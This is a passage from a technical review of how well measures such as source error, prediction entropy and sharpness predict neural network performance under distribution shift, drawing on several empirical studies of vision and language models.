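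The last figure is surprising because source error, one of the two remaining terms, has a rho of 0.712 by itself. Adding the divergence at full weight removed almost all of this predictive power. When Vedantam and colleagues instead fitted the weights of the two terms separately in each environment, one version of the divergence raised rho from 0.712 to 0.753. So the divergence between domains has some predictive value, but the formula gives it the wrong weight. A tighter bound doesn't necessarily predict better. One version that was nearly tight on RotatedMNIST had a rho of 0.422 there, compared with 0.567 on VLCS.

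*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) offers a small parallel in radar imaging. It compares 50 trained models by the share of new images whose internal features resemble those of the training data. This share correlated significantly with accuracy on only one dataset, and the correlation there was modest (0.30 to 0.36, depending on the settings). On an artificially augmented dataset, the correlation was slightly negative.

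### Source error as the baseline to beat

A measure can correlate with shifted error simply because it correlates with source error. To check for this, Vedantam and colleagues fitted the regression

$$\text{predicted shifted error}=\alpha\,\varepsilon_S+\beta\,\mu,$$

where μ is the measure, and computed the rho of its predictions. They did this once with the same α and β for all datasets and environments, and once with separate values for each environment. (The table writes these as "one rule" and "separate rules".) If rho stays at 0.712, the measure adds nothing to source error.

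| Measure | Images it needs | Alone | With source error, one rule | With source error, separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | source | 0.712 | – | – |
| Path norm | none | 0.39 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| Sharpness | source | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Entropy on source images | source | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Entropy on target images | target | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Jacobian norm | target | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
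| Mixup | target | 0.279 | 0.515 | 0.749 |
| Fisher alignment | both | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Feature distance, Gaussian kernel | both | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Feature distance, mean and covariance | both | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

Entropy measures how uncertain a network's predictions are. Mixup blends two images and checks whether the network's output for the blended image is the same blend of its outputs for the two originals. Fisher alignment compares the directions of weight change that most affect the network's outputs on source images with those that most affect its outputs on target images. The two feature distances compare the domains' features without training a classifier to tell the domains apart.

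The path norm looked moderately useful by itself, with a rho of 0.39, but it added nothing when combined with source error, even with separate rules for each environment (0.712). Its ability to predict performance on the target therefore appears to come from its relationship with source accuracy. Sharpness was a weak predictor by itself and raised rho only to 0.713. Both measures added this little even though separate rules have an unrealistic advantage. Fitting them requires the shifted errors of other models in the same environment, which nobody has for a new target. With one rule for all environments, both measures made the predictions slightly worse.

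The path norm's correlation with error also had the opposite sign from the one expected in theory. According to the supplement to *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, networks with larger path norms tended to have lower errors under distribution shift, while in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, larger path norms went with larger in-distribution gaps. If the path norm acts through source error, the reversal must already be present on the source, so distribution shift would not explain it. One possible reason is that the networks in the domain generalization study all trained for 5,000 steps, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained theirs to the same loss. After a fixed number of steps, a small norm may mean that a network hasn't learned much yet.

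A regression of this kind can detect only roughly linear contributions, and its results depend on which measures are included. The supplement lists about 40, but many are variants of the divergence. The list doesn't include margin measures, distance from initialization or spectral norms, so the study leaves open whether any of these would improve on source error.

Combining many measures helped a little. With one rule for all environments, source error, sharpness, both entropies and both feature distances together reached a rho of 0.804, compared with 0.777 for source error and target entropy alone. Vedantam and colleagues also trained 3,000 models on VLCS with CORAL, an algorithm that makes the features of different training domains more alike. Most measures performed about as well as before, but the Jacobian norm and the feature distances did not. The result for the feature distances makes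 sense, since CORAL directly changes what they measure.

### When target accuracy follows source accuracy

The success of source error fits a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If one plots many models with source accuracy on one axis and target accuracy on the other, the points often lie close to a straight line:

$$a_{\text{shifted}}\approx\alpha+\beta\,a_{\text{test}}.$$

*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes this pattern as common in computer vision. If the line fits well and α and β are known, one can predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Estimating α and β requires labeled target data and results from other models.

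On such a line with a positive slope, a measure that ranks source errors correctly also ranks shifted errors correctly. The shift drop behaves differently. Subtracting the equation from the source accuracy gives

$$a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{shifted}}\approx(1-\beta)\,a_{\text{test}}-\alpha.$$

If target accuracy equals β times source accuracy plus α, two models with source accuracies of 80% and 90% score 56% and 68% on the target when β = 1.2 and α = −40. The better model then has the smaller drop (22 points against 24). With β = 0.8 and α = −5, they score 59% and 67%, and the better model has the larger drop (23 points against 21). With β = 1, the drops are equal. A measure that ranks models perfectly by source error can therefore have a rank correlation of 1, 0 or −1 with the drop, depending only on β. Its correlation can reverse under shift without anything unusual happening to the networks.

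What source accuracy leaves unexplained is how far a model lies above or below the line. In the data of Vedantam and colleagues this was a lot: networks with the same source accuracy often differed considerably in target accuracy. Several things can weaken the line or break it:

- **Several targets.** A network trained on digits turned by 30 to 75 degrees has only one source accuracy, but it does better on digits turned by 15 degrees than on upright ones. Each target needs its own line.
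- **Features that mislead on the target.** Suppose that cows stand on grass in nearly all the source photographs and on sand in the target. The more a network relies on the background, the better it may do on the source and the worse on the target, so the line can slope downward.
- **Unbalanced classes.** If 90% of the source examples and 60% of the target examples belong to one class, a model that always answers with that class scores 90% and 60%. Models like this can produce an orderly plot although they have learned nothing about the inputs.

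*Data Curation Matters* studies a case similar to the last one. It links the collapse of models trained on uncurated text embeddings (numerical representations of text) to spurious predictions of performance under shift. Because shifts often come with unbalanced classes, it plots the macro F1 score, which weights every class equally, instead of accuracy.

Work from 2025 treats the linear relation between source and target accuracy as something to check for each shift rather than assume. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), for example, computes Kendall's tau between source and target accuracy for 3,000 architectures on eight shifted datasets, and breaks some of these down further by type of shift. If every gain on the source carries over to the target, the benchmark probably contains few features that help on one and mislead on the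 other. Such a benchmark is a poor test of whether a measure can detect reliance on those features, and a good score on it mostly shows that the measure tracks source accuracy.

### What unlabeled target images add

Unlike source error, unlabeled target images can provide information about the target domain. They are often easy to collect, since a camera in a new place produces images before anyone labels them.

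The most successful measure in the study by Vedantam and colleagues was the entropy of the network's predictions on target images. For one image, the entropy is $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. A network whose predictions have high entropy on many target images probably misclassifies many of them.

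Averaged over everything, target entropy beat source error by 0.734 to 0.712, but the results by dataset are less favorable:

| Measure | RotatedMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.744 | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| Entropy on target images | 0.853 | 0.662 | 0.557 |
| Jacobian norm on target images | about 0.83 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.585 | 0.212 | 0.368 |

Entropy came out ahead only on the rotated digits, which supplied about half of the models. If each dataset had equal weight, source error would be slightly ahead, at 0.700 to entropy's 0.691. Vedantam and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the result on digits. A network trained on digits turned by 30 to 75 degrees has the same source error whether the target is 0 or 15 degrees, but it is more confident at 15 degrees, where it also performs better. Entropy's advantage may therefore come partly from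 detecting easier targets, which is useful but is not the same as identifying better models.

The Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the pixels, depends even more on the dataset. Its rho was about 0.83 on the rotated digits and close to 0 on PACS and VLCS, so the overall average of 0.420 is far from its value on any of the three. Rotation moves a digit gradually away from the training images, so the network's local behavior may indicate how well it handles rotated digits. Sketches differ from photographs by much more than small pixel changes, which could explain the failure on PACS, but this hardly explains the result on VLCS, where all the images are photographs. Fisher alignment was weaker but positive on all three datasets.

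Neighborhood invariance is a related measure that also needs no labels. To compute it, one makes several altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colors, and finds the share that receives the network's most common answer. If a network labels eight of ten copies "dog", the value is 0.8, whether or not the image shows a dog. The network's score is the average over many target images. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes neighborhood invariance as a complexity measure that remains robust under distribution shift where other methods fail. The reasoning is that a network that ignores such alterations effectively has fewer kinds of input to handle, so its function is simpler.

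Unlike the Jacobian norm, neighborhood invariance covers changes that are large in pixels but leave the object recognizable. Its value depends on the alterations used, which need to resemble the ways the target varies. A high value doesn't guarantee good performance. A network that labels every image "dog" has a perfect neighborhood invariance of 1, and a network that relies on the background may give the same wrong label however the image is cropped. The measure is more informative when the models compared already do well on the source, because this excludes networks that give every image the same label, though not those that rely on the background.

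Other methods use the target images to estimate accuracy, not just to rank the models. Nakai and colleagues distinguish one such method, ATC, from their own measures because it uses more information and estimates a different quantity. If the network is 90% accurate on the source data, ATC chooses the confidence threshold that 90% of the source predictions exceed. If 70% of the target predictions exceed the same threshold, ATC estimates that the target accuracy is 70%. This works as long as confidence and correctness are related in the same way on both distributions.

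*ALSA* (2025) compares a newer method, which uses the network's raw class scores, with several older ones on a range of shifts. Each older method's accuracy estimate was off by more than 10 percentage points on at least one dataset. The newer method's error stayed below 10 points on all of them, including corrupted images where the true accuracy had fallen by more than 30 points.

No method that estimates accuracy from unlabeled data can work on every shift. Two hospitals could have identical images but draw the line between "suspicious" and "harmless" in different places. A network would give the same answers at both, so any method based on its outputs and the images would produce the same estimate, even though the network's accuracy would differ. Unlabeled data can reveal that the images have changed, but predicting accuracy also requires an assumption about how the labels relate to the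 images.

### Sharper fine-tuned models with smaller gaps

The study by Vedantam and colleagues gives little information on whether sharper networks perform better or worse on a new domain. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Nakai and colleagues found that sharper networks tended to have larger gaps on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Unexpectedly, among networks fine-tuned on PACS and VLCS, sharper ones had smaller gaps. The main study in the later version omits the PACS and VLCS experiments and uses only the CIFAR-10 images.

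For each of the four held-out domains in a dataset, Nakai and colleagues trained only 12 models, combining four learning rates with three values of weight decay. They used the same optimizer, batch size and random seed throughout. The table shows Kendall's tau, averaged over the domains. A negative tau means that models with higher values of the measure tended to have smaller gaps.

| Measure | PACS, in-distribution gap | PACS, train-to-shifted gap | VLCS, in-distribution gap | VLCS, train-to-shifted gap |
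|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature in the steepest direction | −0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Sum of curvatures | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| One-step sharpness | −0.31 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Sharpness scaled to each weight | −0.51 | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Steepest rise over several step sizes | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Variance of the gradient | −0.64 | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.30 |
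| Distance from initialization | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Sharpness already correlates negatively with the gap on the source domains (the in-distribution columns), so the reversal is between the CIFAR-10 networks and the fine-tuned networks and does not come from the domain shift. Moving to a new domain weakened most of the PACS correlations and left the curvature results on VLCS about the same.

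Some of the values are not clearly different from zero. If a measure and the gap were unrelated, tau over 12 models would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and its average over four independent domains would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The curvature results under shift are around three times 0.11, but those for one-step sharpness are close to 0.11 and could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the same 12 settings recur in every domain.

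The sign of the correlation also depends on the formula. Nakai and colleagues use "adaptive sharpness" to mean the steepest rise in loss over several step sizes, relative to the size of the step, and its correlation is positive on both datasets. Adaptive sharpness in the usual sense corresponds to the fourth row and has a negative correlation. Correlations for inverse margins are close to zero throughout.

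Nakai and colleagues offer an explanation that none of their experiments test. A network trained on a large dataset may already sit in a broad, flat region of the loss, and adapting it well to a particular domain may require moving to a sharper minimum within that region. They suggest that future work measure flatness relative to the pretrained starting point. The explanation doesn't quite fit the setting, because the networks adapted to the source domains and never trained on the target. A sharper minimum that suits the source domains might explain a smaller gap there, but it would take a further argument to explain a smaller gap on an unseen domain.

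The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. When only the learning rate changed, the steepest curvature had a tau of −0.64 with the in-distribution gap on PACS, and distance from initialization had a tau of 0.83. When only weight decay changed, both taus were −0.08. A higher learning rate probably moves the weights farther from their pretrained values and into flatter regions. If it also erases some of what the network learned from ImageNet, the gap would grow, and flatter networks would have larger gaps even though flatness didn't cause them.

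The results don't support unfinished training as another explanation. A network that hasn't yet fitted its training data can have large gradients, high curvature and a small gap. But models with small gaps should then also have higher loss, so the tau between loss and the in-distribution gap should be negative. It was 0.16 on PACS and 0.02 on VLCS.

Because learning rate accounts for so much of the variation, these results also don't show what happens when researchers seek flat regions, for example by averaging weights. To test whether pretraining is what changes the sign, researchers could train the same architecture on PACS from scratch and from pretrained weights, with several seeds and at matched training loss.

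## Sharpness in vision and language transformers

Transformers are networks built from attention layers, which let each part of an input use information from the other parts. Most language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Sharpness predicts their errors poorly even without a distribution shift, and under some shifts flatter models tend to make more errors. In one collection of 72 image classifiers, sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.20 with error on ordinary test images and −0.58 with error on a set of unusually difficult photographs.

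That result comes from *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues. Earlier evidence in favor of sharpness came mostly from convolutional networks and small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The paper tests whether that evidence extends to transformers, larger datasets and fine-tuned models, using versions of sharpness that avoid a known flaw.

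### Rescaling and adaptive sharpness

Sharpness is flawed as a measure because it can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, let a network with weights $u$ and $v$ have output $f(x)=uvx$ and loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give $f(x)=x$ and a loss of zero. The curvature in the steepest direction at such a minimum is $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second network appears about fifty times as sharp.

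Large ReLU networks have the same problem, because one can rescale neighboring layers in the same way. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes this for networks with one hidden layer. Some of the flat directions in their loss come from how the weights represent the function rather than from the function itself.

Adaptive sharpness lets each weight change only in proportion to its size:

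$$S_{\max}=\mathbb{E}_{B}\,\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|w_i|} L_B(w+\delta)-L_B(w).$$

Here $B$ is a small batch of training examples (256 in the main experiments), and the result is averaged over batches. A radius ρ of 0.002 allows each weight to change by at most 0.2% of its value. In the two-weight example, the weight of 10 can now change ten times as much as a weight of 1, and the weight of 0.1 a tenth as much, so both networks have the same adaptive sharpness. The average-case version scales its random changes the same way.

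Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Suppose a network gives the right class a score of 2 and the wrong class a score of 0. Multiplying the last layer by 10 turns these scores into 20 and 0. Every answer stays the same, but the loss is now almost zero and hardly reacts to small changes of the weights, so the network looks much flatter. Logit normalization removes this effect by dividing the $K$ class scores (the logits) by their standard deviation before computing the loss:

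$$\tilde f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{\tfrac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(f(x)_i-\bar f(x)\big)^2}}.$$

The standard deviation of 2 and 0 is 1, and that of 20 and 0 is 10, so both networks have normalized scores of 2 and 0.

### Four collections of models

Andriushchenko and colleagues computed these measures for four collections:

- **Vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** The 56 models combine seven kinds of data augmentation, two values of weight decay, two learning rates for a final round of training, and dropout and stochastic depth (which skips layers at random) either both on or both off. Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%.
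- **CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.** CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained on a very large set of captioned pictures. The collection has 71 fine-tuned versions, with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings, plus the base model.
- **BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI.** BERT is a language model, and MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The 50 models differ only in their random seeds.
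- **Small networks trained on CIFAR-10.** Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers themselves, and kept those with a training error of at most 1%.

They mainly report Kendall's tau between sharpness and error, on both the source and the targets. A positive value means that flatter models tended to have lower error. They compare models only within a collection, not across architectures, because different architectures have different loss surfaces.

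For the ImageNet and CLIP models, they also used the gap (the error on each test set minus the training error), and the correlations changed only slightly. Using the gap makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10 because all the training errors are close to zero.

### Flatter CLIP models with more errors

The CLIP models show the largest change between source and target. ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, has images that closely resemble ImageNet's. The other targets differ more. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that an earlier classifier misclassified.

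| Adaptive sharpness | Radius | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.06 | −0.37 | −0.48 | −0.57 |
| Worst-case | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.18 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| Worst-case | 0.004 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.51 | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Worst-case, normalized | 0.002 | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.39 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
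| Average-case | 0.001 | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.26 | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Average-case, normalized | 0.001 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.33 |
| Average-case, normalized | 0.004 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

In the second row, the flatter of two models had the lower error in 60% of pairs on ImageNet but in only 21% of pairs on ImageNet-A. If sharpness were unrelated to error, tau over 72 independent models would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the tau for ImageNet-A is far outside the range expected by chance.

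Accuracy on ImageNet was a weak predictor of accuracy on ImageNet-A for these models, unlike in the collections where target accuracy is linearly related to source accuracy. If the two datasets ranked the models in the same order, sharpness would have the same tau with both. The two taus were 0.20 and −0.58, which is only possible if the datasets rank at least 39% of model pairs in opposite orders.

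Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 12 combinations of sharpness definition and radius, and on each of the four distant targets, 11 of the 12 correlations were negative. Their size varies widely, though. For normalized average-case sharpness, raising the radius from 0.001 to 0.004 changes tau on ImageNet-R from −0.36 to 0.26. On ImageNet itself, all 12 values are between −0.21 and 0.21.

### The learning-rate explanation

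Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate, and that a high learning rate can be good or bad depending on where training starts. The argument has four steps:

1. **High learning rates lead to flatter solutions.** Suppose the loss has curvature λ in some direction and the learning rate is η. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows and training can't settle there. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on the curvature is 200, and with 0.1 it is only 20.
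2. **When training starts from random weights, a high learning rate often helps.** Large steps add noise, which can keep the network from fitting accidents of the training set. The flatter networks then tend to be the more accurate ones.
3. **In fine-tuning, a high learning rate changes the pretrained features more.** CLIP learned its features from far more varied images than ImageNet contains, and they work well on many kinds of pictures.
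4. **The damage shows mainly on the target.** Features that have moved toward ImageNet still suit ImageNet's test images, but they may no longer suit paintings or odd photographs. The flattest models, which had the highest learning rates, then make the most errors there.

The limit of 2/η applies to plain curvature, and it is less clear in theory why adaptive sharpness should follow the learning rate. Adaptive sharpness did follow it in practice, both on CIFAR-10 and among the CLIP models. CLIP models fine-tuned with higher learning rates also tended to have higher error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but not on ImageNet. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the CLIP models differ in several settings at once. A more direct test would compare many models fine-tuned with the same learning rate.

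The same explanation may apply to the pretrained networks on PACS and VLCS, although their correlations were already negative on the source.

### Collections that the learning rate doesn't explain

The BERT models come close to providing the test just described, because they were all trained with the same learning rate. Their error rates on MNLI are nearly identical, but they differ widely on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial similarity. For instance, "The judge thanked the clerk" doesn't follow from "The judge was thanked by the clerk", though every word of the shorter sentence appears in the longer one. On pairs of this kind, called lexical overlap, the models' error rates range from about 45% to 95%.

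Worst-case sharpness was nearly useless here, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.09 on lexical overlap, so Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness can't distinguish between the BERT models. But some of their average-case correlations are much stronger. At a radius of 0.2 and without logit normalization, tau was −0.58 on lexical overlap, −0.39 on a second part of HANS and 0.16 on a third. All 12 combinations gave a negative value on lexical overlap. Something other than the learning rate must make the flatter models worse on lexical overlap, and the paper doesn't identify it.

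Among the 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation for worst-case sharpness without normalization was already −0.42 on ImageNet. Under distribution shift, it weakened to −0.27 on ImageNet-R and was nearly unchanged on ImageNet-A, at −0.41. With normalization, all three correlations were close to zero. Worst-case sharpness mainly separated the models trained with dropout and stochastic depth from those trained without them, and these two groups didn't differ consistently in error.

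Average-case sharpness gave very different results for the same 56 models. At a radius of 0.05, tau on ImageNet was −0.55 without logit normalization and 0.46 with it. The normalized version also had positive correlations on all the targets, from 0.31 on ImageNet-A to 0.44 on ImageNet-V2. This is the best result for flatness in the study, but it didn't hold for a similar collection of 54 vision transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. For those models, the same measure had correlations between −0.11 and −0.06 on every test set.

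The CIFAR-10 networks were meant to rule out simpler explanations for these failures. Transformers might be a special case, ImageNet might be too large, or the ImageNet models might have stopped too far from a minimum, where worst-case sharpness at a small radius measures the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. If one of these were the whole explanation, sharpness should have predicted generalization for residual networks that fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

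Among residual networks with the same data augmentation and the same use of mixup (training on blends of two images), flatter networks usually had lower error. Across all the residual networks, the rank correlation between sharpness and error (tau) at a radius of 0.001 was 0.30 with logit normalization and −0.36 without it. On corrupted images, it was 0.18 with normalization and −0.42 without. For the vision transformers, tau was negative both with and without normalization, at −0.20 and −0.68 on normal images and −0.23 and −0.63 on corrupted ones.

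On CIFAR-10, the choice of radius affected tau more than the distribution shift did. For the residual networks without logit normalization, raising the radius from 0.001 to 0.004 changed tau on normal images from −0.36 to 0.25, so a study that tried only one radius could have reported either a negative or a positive tau. Moving from normal to corrupted images at the smaller radius changed tau by only 0.06.

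### Why two kinds of sharpness can disagree

Sharpness may need a different definition for each kind of data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a coefficient $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ and sums the results. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the plain sharpness at a minimum depends only on the weights. Up to a constant factor, average-case sharpness is $\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$ and worst-case sharpness is $\max_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$.

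Doubling every $u_i$ and halving every $v_i$ changes both values but leaves the coefficients alone, so the perturbations need rescaling. The curvature along $u_i$ is $v_i^2$. Scaling the changes to $u_i$ by $\sqrt{|u_i/v_i|}$ multiplies this curvature by $|u_i/v_i|$, which gives $|u_iv_i|=|\beta_i|$. Doing the same for $v_i$, with the fraction inverted, leads to

$$S_{\text{avg}}\propto\sum_i|\beta_i|=\|\beta\|_1,\qquad S_{\max}\propto\max_i|\beta_i|=\|\beta\|_\infty .$$

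Average-case sharpness has become the l1 norm of the coefficients, and worst-case sharpness has become the largest coefficient. These can rank two solutions in opposite orders:

| Coefficients | Average-case | Worst-case | Average-case, scaled by weight size | Worst-case, scaled by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 |

The solution (3, 0, 0) is flatter by average-case sharpness, but (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) is flatter by worst-case sharpness. The last two columns use the more common scaling by $|w_i|$, which leads to squared norms. With that scaling, (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) is flatter by both measures. Changing the scaling therefore reverses the average-case ranking, even though both scalings solve the problem of doubling and halving.

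Neither solution is better in general. A small l1 norm is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, because most of the true coefficients are then zero, but a small maximum is a better sign if all the inputs matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task with 200 inputs, 90% of which had no effect. The average-case measure had a tau of about 0.8 with the test loss, while worst-case sharpness could correlate negatively with it.

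(The exact formulas are an idealization. With fewer examples than inputs, as in this task, the inputs can't all be uncorrelated in the training data. The l1 norm was still a good approximation to average-case sharpness in the trained networks.)

The example has no distribution shift, but it suggests one way a shift could make a measure fail. If the best definition of sharpness depends on which inputs matter, a definition that works for the source may not work for a target where different inputs matter. Choosing the definition would then require knowledge of the target. One can work out which definition to use for a diagonal network, but nobody knows how to do this for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

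### Correcting for the symmetries of attention

Another possibility is that adaptive sharpness measures the wrong thing in transformers. An attention layer compares two parts of an input using a product of two weight matrices, $W_QW_K^\top$. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and undoing the effect in $W_K$ leaves the product unchanged. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out that adaptive sharpness accounts for rescaling individual weights but not for this larger family of changes. They calculate that these changes make half the dimensions of the weight space redundant in an attention layer with square matrices.

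Rotating the weights can change adaptive sharpness even when the model's output stays the same. Let $q$ and $k$ be two short lists of weights that affect the output only through $q\cdot k=\sum_i q_ik_i$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(q\cdot k-1)^2$. With $q=k=(1,0)$ the loss is zero. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives $q=k=(0.71,0.71)$, which leaves $q\cdot k$ at 1 and the loss at zero. For small perturbations, worst-case adaptive sharpness (with a limit on the total size of the scaled change) is proportional to $2\sum_i q_i^2k_i^2$, which is 2 before the rotation and 1 after it. Plain sharpness is the same in both cases, so the sensitivity to rotation comes from the same adaptive scaling that removes sensitivity to rescaling.

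Da Silva and colleagues treat all weight settings that such changes connect as a single point. They then measure how fast the loss rises as one moves away from that point, using a notion of distance that gives the same result for every equivalent setting. The shortest paths in this geometry are curved. Following them only to first order gives back adaptive sharpness, and the improvement comes from the higher-order terms. They call the result geodesic sharpness and tried it with two notions of distance:

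| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first distance | Geodesic, second distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The numbers are Kendall's tau correlations with the in-distribution gap, or with the test loss for the diagonal networks. The correction made every correlation stronger, but the sign differs between tasks. Flatter BERT models had smaller gaps, while flatter CLIP models had larger ones. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone can explain this difference.

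There is a plausible explanation for the diagonal networks. Their task was modeled on the earlier one, in which 90% of the inputs have no effect, so a good solution has a few large coefficients. Such a solution should have high worst-case sharpness, and all three measures in the table are worst-case measures. There is no comparable argument for CLIP.

The CLIP row also complicates the earlier result. For the same 72 models, da Silva and colleagues report a tau of −0.41 between adaptive sharpness and the ImageNet gap, while Andriushchenko and colleagues report 0.20 between adaptive sharpness and ImageNet error. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that switching from error to gap made little difference, so the discrepancy more likely comes from how each study computed sharpness. One limits the total size of the scaled perturbation, and the other limits the change to each weight. If the geodesic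 version is the better measure, flatter CLIP models were already worse on ImageNet, and the shift to ImageNet-A didn't reverse the sign of the correlation. Da Silva and colleagues' main results don't include shifted data, so this remains uncertain.

### Sharpness of single layers

Averaging over a whole network could also hide what happens in individual layers. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, looked at this in nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The setting is a technique that mixes the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model,

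$$w_\alpha=\alpha\,w_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

in the hope that some mixture will do better on shifted images than the original model. On ImageNet-A, some of the nine gained accuracy this way. For others, no mixture beat the original.

The sharpness of the whole network didn't track the accuracy of the mixtures, and flatter mixtures tended to be less accurate. Abdollahpoorrostam then perturbed one layer at a time. Each model that failed to improve had at least one layer whose sharpness was almost zero. In the models that improved, such a layer appeared at the mixture where accuracy peaked. In two of the models that failed to improve, zeroing a random half of the weights in these layers before mixing prevented the collapse in accuracy.

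This result is suggestive, but the sample is small. A layer with almost no sharpness appears in both successful and failing models, so telling them apart requires looking at where along the path it appears. The paper plots the relationship for individual models but gives no correlation coefficients. Abdollahpoorrostam also computed sharpness on labeled images from ImageNet-A, whereas a generalization measure uses only the training data. With those labels, one could measure the accuracy of each mixture directly.

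### Sharpness as a property of the learned function

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, question whether sharpness indicates bad generalization. They argue that it reflects how complicated or tightly constrained the learned function is, and that some tasks require such a function.

They illustrate this with small networks trained to tell apart points on two circles, one inside the other. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks became sharper because the boundary had less room, although every network classified all the training and test points correctly. Networks trained on randomly relabeled points were sharper still and generalized badly. High sharpness can therefore accompany either a correct boundary in a narrow gap or memorized random labels.

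They then trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with several common techniques for improving generalization. For each of ten random seeds, all versions started from the same weights and trained on the data in the same order. The table shows averages. "Relative flatness", despite its name, is higher for sharper networks. It combines the curvature of the loss in the last layer with the size of that layer's weights, so rescaling layers doesn't affect it. SAM is sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that the next section covers.

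| Training | Relative flatness | Test accuracy, % | Accuracy on corrupted images, % | Shift drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35 | 72.0 | 58.6 | 13.4 |
| Weight decay | 60 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 13.5 |
| SAM | 75 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 13.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 89 | 80.2 | 67.1 | 13.1 |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 88.6 | 68.8 | 19.8 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 90.8 | 71.4 | 19.4 |

The flattest networks were among the least accurate on corrupted images, and the sharpest were the most accurate. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe this as better robustness, which is right if robustness means a low shifted error. But the two sharpest kinds of network also had the largest shift drop, because augmentation raised accuracy by about 17 points on normal images and by only 10 on corrupted ones.

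Even this pattern depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, augmentation again made pretrained networks much sharper, but this time the sharper networks had the smaller shift drop. Test accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 50.8%, while accuracy on corrupted images rose from 28.3% to 34.5%, so the drop fell from 22.0 to 16.3 points.

Differences in confidence may explain some of the increase in sharpness. The plain networks fit their training images perfectly and with a very low loss, which makes a network look flat. The networks trained with augmentation got about 1% of the original training images wrong (about 2% if also trained with SAM) and were probably less confident on the rest. Rescaling layers doesn't affect relative flatness, but the measure doesn't include logit normalization, which changed the sign of the correlation for the ImageNet transformers. Repeating the comparison with normalized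 logits or at equal training loss would help test this explanation.

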